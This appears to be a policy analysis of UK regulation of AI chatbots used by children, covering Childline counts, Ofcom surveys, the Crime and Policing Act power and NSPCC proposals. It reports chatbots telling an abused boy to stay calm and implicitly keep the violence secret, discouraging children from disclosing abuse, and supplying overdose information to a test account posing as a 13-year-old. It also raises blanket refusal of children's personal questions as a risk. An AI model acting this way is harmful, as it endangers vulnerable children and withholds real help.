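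Chris Sherwood, writing in The House, called the chatbot's reply "dangerous and wrong" and said it should have directed the boy to a confidential service such as Childline. Staying calm might get a boy through one car journey, but as general advice it makes him responsible for his father's violence and keeps the violence secret. The published account does not name the chatbot and gives only the boy's own summary of the reply, so he may have left out more useful advice. The NSPCC told Martin of other cases in which chatbots had discouraged children from telling safe adults about abuse, or had told them that what was happening to them was not abuse. Children had also used AI to rate their bodies and plan long fasts.

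### What the count measures

To count mentions of social media platforms, NSPCC staff search counsellors' notes for relevant keywords, according to the notes to *The government must be tougher on social media platforms* (2026). The search covers all sessions, whatever the child's main concern, and includes neutral and positive mentions. Fewer than a third of the sessions in which TikTok came up were about online problems.

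The AI figure appears to come from the same kind of search. If so, it would include a girl who mentions revising with ChatGPT before describing a panic attack, but omit a boy who followed a chatbot's bad advice and never mentioned the chatbot.

The wellbeing figure is 52% of the AI sessions, and NSPCC's *More than half of all Childline counselling sessions support children* gives the same percentage for mental and emotional health across all sessions in 2024/25. The two categories may not match exactly, but children who mention AI to Childline seem about as likely as other children who contact it to be seeking help with their mental health. The total number of sessions that year implies that AI came up in only about one in 200.

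The fourfold rise is harder to dismiss. Sessions about online harms in general grew by 30% in the year to March 2026 (NSPCC, 2026), so a busier service explains little of it. More children using chatbots could explain much of it, and counsellors may also have become more likely to record mentions of chatbots. The count cannot show whether chatbots became more dangerous or more children used them, and it cannot give a rate of harm because it excludes children who use chatbots and never contact Childline.

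### How many children use chatbots, and why

Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged eight to 17, and their parents, in August and September 2026. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports that 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the 81% figure only for ages 11 to 17, so use among younger children may be lower. Among child users, 35% use chatbots daily.

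Of the users, 53% cited schoolwork as a reason and 9% cited company or having someone to talk to. In an earlier Ofcom survey, reported by the news site DIGIT, 11% of all children aged eight to 17 said they had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". The two surveys used different wording and their figures cover different groups, so they are not evidence that this use has fallen.

The 9% probably understates how many children take personal problems to a chatbot. A boy who asks one what to do about his father wants advice, and might not describe that as using it for company. Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025) found that 23% of child users had sought advice from chatbots, and that 12% talked to them because they had no one else to talk to. Some harms may build up over many conversations. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, considers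 chatbots that seem attentive and adapt to what a user has already told them. A child could come to rely on one without receiving a message that a moderator would remove. Researchers do not yet know how often this happens.

### The gap in the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines and services where users share content, so whether it applies to a chatbot depends on how the chatbot works. Ofcom wrote to companies to explain this in November 2024, after a US teenager died following a relationship with a chatbot and people made chatbots imitating dead children, including the British teenagers Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. According to Nation.Cymru, Ofcom told them the Act covered sites where users can share a chatbot's output or chatbots they have made. Lindsey Fussell, then Ofcom's interim head of online safety, urged companies to prepare before the duties took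 effect.

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. A companion app that answers only from its own model could meet all three conditions. These conditions do not determine the risk to a child, because bad advice is just as dangerous when the chatbot has not searched the web.

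Peers thought the position unclear even for a chatbot that does search. One told the House of Lords about a test in which the Online Safety Act Network, a campaign group, opened a ChatGPT account as a 13-year-old. The chatbot was discussing self-harm within two minutes and had supplied information about overdosing within 40 minutes, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. One test cannot show how often this happens, but it is better evidence than a child's recollection because the testers saw the replies themselves.

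### A power to make rules

Ofcom again pointed out the Act's limits on 3 February 2026, in an update on its investigation into X over the Grok images (Ofcom (2026)). Less than two weeks later Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to close the loophole. The UK government's press release, *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"* (2026), said ministers would "force all AI chatbot providers" to follow the Act's duties on illegal content. Its notes said only that an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill would "allow the government to require" this.

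Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulation, and both Houses must approve the change. The regulations could give AI companies duties like those of social networks and let Ofcom fine companies that break them. The power took effect when the Act became law on 29 April, but it places no duty on any chatbot company until ministers use it. They must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have put draft regulations before Parliament by then.

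Ministers' power is also limited to reducing risks from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI to commit or assist certain offences. Telling a boy not to provoke his father is not a crime, so regulations under section 248 could not require a chatbot to give a better answer.

In the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), ministers defended the approach by arguing that chatbots work differently from search engines and social networks, and that the government would not know which duties were effective until it had consulted. That is a good reason to leave the details to regulations, but it does not explain why the power excludes legal harms whatever the consultation finds.

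Baroness Kidron wanted Parliament to act at once. On 18 March, the Lords approved amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content (RPC, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, 2026). MPs rejected the idea in April (Figueiredo, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*, 2026). On 16 April, Kidron asked the Lords to insist on it, but they refused by 121 votes to 115 (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026).

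In that last debate, Kidron complained of "process, not action" and said the promised regulations would give parents nowhere to go, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Another peer said the progress report would "protect absolutely no one today" (Parallel Parliament). The minister, Lord Hanson, replied that they shared an aim and disagreed only about the most enforceable way to reach it. He had a point about the method. Because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, a strict criminal offence could catch a company that had tested its product carefully. But the government's choice left the gap open until ministers wrote the rules.

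The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which passed on the same day, may reach further. It allows ministers to make internet services restrict children's access to the service or to particular features. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) says ministers must use these powers as they consider appropriate after their consultation on children's wellbeing online. In that consultation, ministers asked about minimum ages, time limits and limits on features for AI chatbots, none of which depends on the content being illegal.

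| Situation | Duties under the Online Safety Act | What ministers could add |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot searches several websites, or users can share its output with one another | Duties on illegal content, and on harmful content if children are likely to use it | Duties on illegal content designed for AI |
| A self-contained chatbot produces illegal text | None | Duties on illegal content, under the Crime and Policing Act |
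| A self-contained chatbot gives a child bad but legal advice | None | Limits on children's access or on features, under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act |

In the last case, ministers could keep a child away from the chatbot or remove some of its features, but neither measure would directly improve the chatbot's advice.

### What the NSPCC asked for in 2026

The government's consultation ran from 2 March to 26 May. The NSPCC's *How can we help make children safe online?* (2026) sets out the three changes the charity wanted. Platforms should have to prove they are safe and suitable before children can use them, with age limits based on risk, like film ratings. The law should ban design features that keep children scrolling. Companies should also build safety into every device, platform and AI tool, which for chatbots includes not giving children dangerous or misleading information.

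Lewis Keller, who works on policy at the charity, told Martin that personalised encounters with chatbots "should be removed for child users". He also wanted Ofcom to work with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, on risks specific to chatbots.

Removing personalisation would address the dependence that Ofcom's discussion paper describes, because a chatbot that does not remember a child or act as a friend is probably harder to get attached to. But removing it would have done little for the 16-year-old, who could have received the same advice from a chatbot with no memory. A chatbot that remembered earlier conversations might have been more likely to detect that the violence was continuing. The ban would also have to define personalisation carefully, because a maths tutor that remembers which topics a pupil finds hard is personalised too.

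The boy's case better supports the duty of care that the NSPCC had wanted since January 2025. Under such a duty, companies would have to consider what children are likely to tell a chatbot, which obviously includes violence at home. They could then test whether the chatbot recognises it and suggests someone who can help. Parliament would not need to list every kind of bad reply in advance.

Reasonable care is hard to define. A company worried about fines might make its chatbot refuse any personal question from a child, which would be easy to defend but wouldn't help the child. Ofcom would therefore need to judge how well a chatbot helps children in trouble, as well as what it avoids saying. Testers with the AI Security Institute's technical skills could help, if people who understand child protection decide what counts as a good answer.

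### The social media ban

On 15 June 2026 the government announced a ban on social media for under-16s, due to take effect in spring 2027. The NSPCC had not led the calls for one. Before the consultation, its *Government must stand up to big tech* argued that the charity's own three measures went further, but that a ban would be "better than nothing" if ministers did not act. In February Sherwood said the measures Starmer had proposed would protect children far better than a blanket ban, if ministers delivered them quickly.

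The charity called the announcement an important moment but said a ban was not enough. NSPCC's *Demanding a safer online world for children* says that around 70% of children in Australia, which already has a ban, still use the banned platforms. The charity also objects that ministers plan to ban only two harmful features for children, livestreaming and messages from strangers. This is consistent with its earlier position, though accepting a ban it had called second best made it easier for the charity to keep asking ministers for more.

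The NSPCC fears that under-16s who lose social media under the ban will turn to less protected services, including AI. No figures yet show this happening. If it does, some children will move from platforms with duties under the Online Safety Act to chatbots that have none, unless ministers have changed the rules by then.

Lord Nash, a Conservative peer who pushed for the ban, would apply the same age limit to chatbots. He told Martin that social media had come for children's attention and AI was "now coming for their affection". He and the NSPCC both want companies to prove their products safe first, but the charity would set limits according to risk and remove particular features. Its approach fits Ofcom's survey better, because schoolwork is the most common use in the published figures and a flat ban would end that for under-16s along with the riskier conversations.

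Like the NSPCC, the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity set up in Molly Russell's memory, welcomed the February announcement. Its chief executive, Andy Burrows, then called for a new Online Safety Act. A new Act would take longer than regulations but could cover harms that are not illegal, which section 248 cannot.

### Replies from companies and carers

OpenAI told Martin that ChatGPT applies "teen safeguards by default" if a user gives an age under 18 or the system judges that they are probably that young. The company has also worked with mental health experts so that ChatGPT recognises distress more reliably and guides people towards help in the real world. This is close to what Sherwood wanted for the boy, so it is feasible. But OpenAI adopted these safeguards voluntarily, and other companies don't have to do the same.

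Google has taken a different position, according to Chi Onwurah, who recalled its representative telling the Commons science and technology committee that its AI gives information, not advice. Onwurah doubted that a child would see the difference. The boy took what he read as advice, and it included instructions on how to behave.

A better argument for chatbots is that many children have little other support. Connie Muttock, head of policy at the Centre for Young Lives, put the "treatment gap" in children's mental health at 55% and thought that safe chatbots could lead children to the right support without stigma, if that support existed. The government also sees a role for chatbots in early conversations and pointing people to information, but not in diagnosis. Debbie Keenan, a counsellor, accepted that chatbots might offer quick coping strategies but warned that vulnerable people could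 become more isolated. She also pointed out that chatbots, unlike therapists, cannot act immediately when a child seems to be in danger.

Age checks on chatbots, which the NSPCC wants to be "highly effective", would burden adults, as they would on phones. Estimating age from how people use the service spares most adults from showing identification, but it will let some 13-year-olds through and put some adults on the teenage version. A document check is more accurate, but it requires people to prove who they are to a service with which many of them discuss their health or marriage.

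A rule that chatbots must send children to Childline would protect them only if urgent cases then reached someone who could intervene. In June 2026 the NSPCC referred itself to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, over high-risk child contacts that it had not passed to councils. A counsellor is still a better confidant than a chatbot for a boy whose father kicks him, because a counsellor can raise the alarm.
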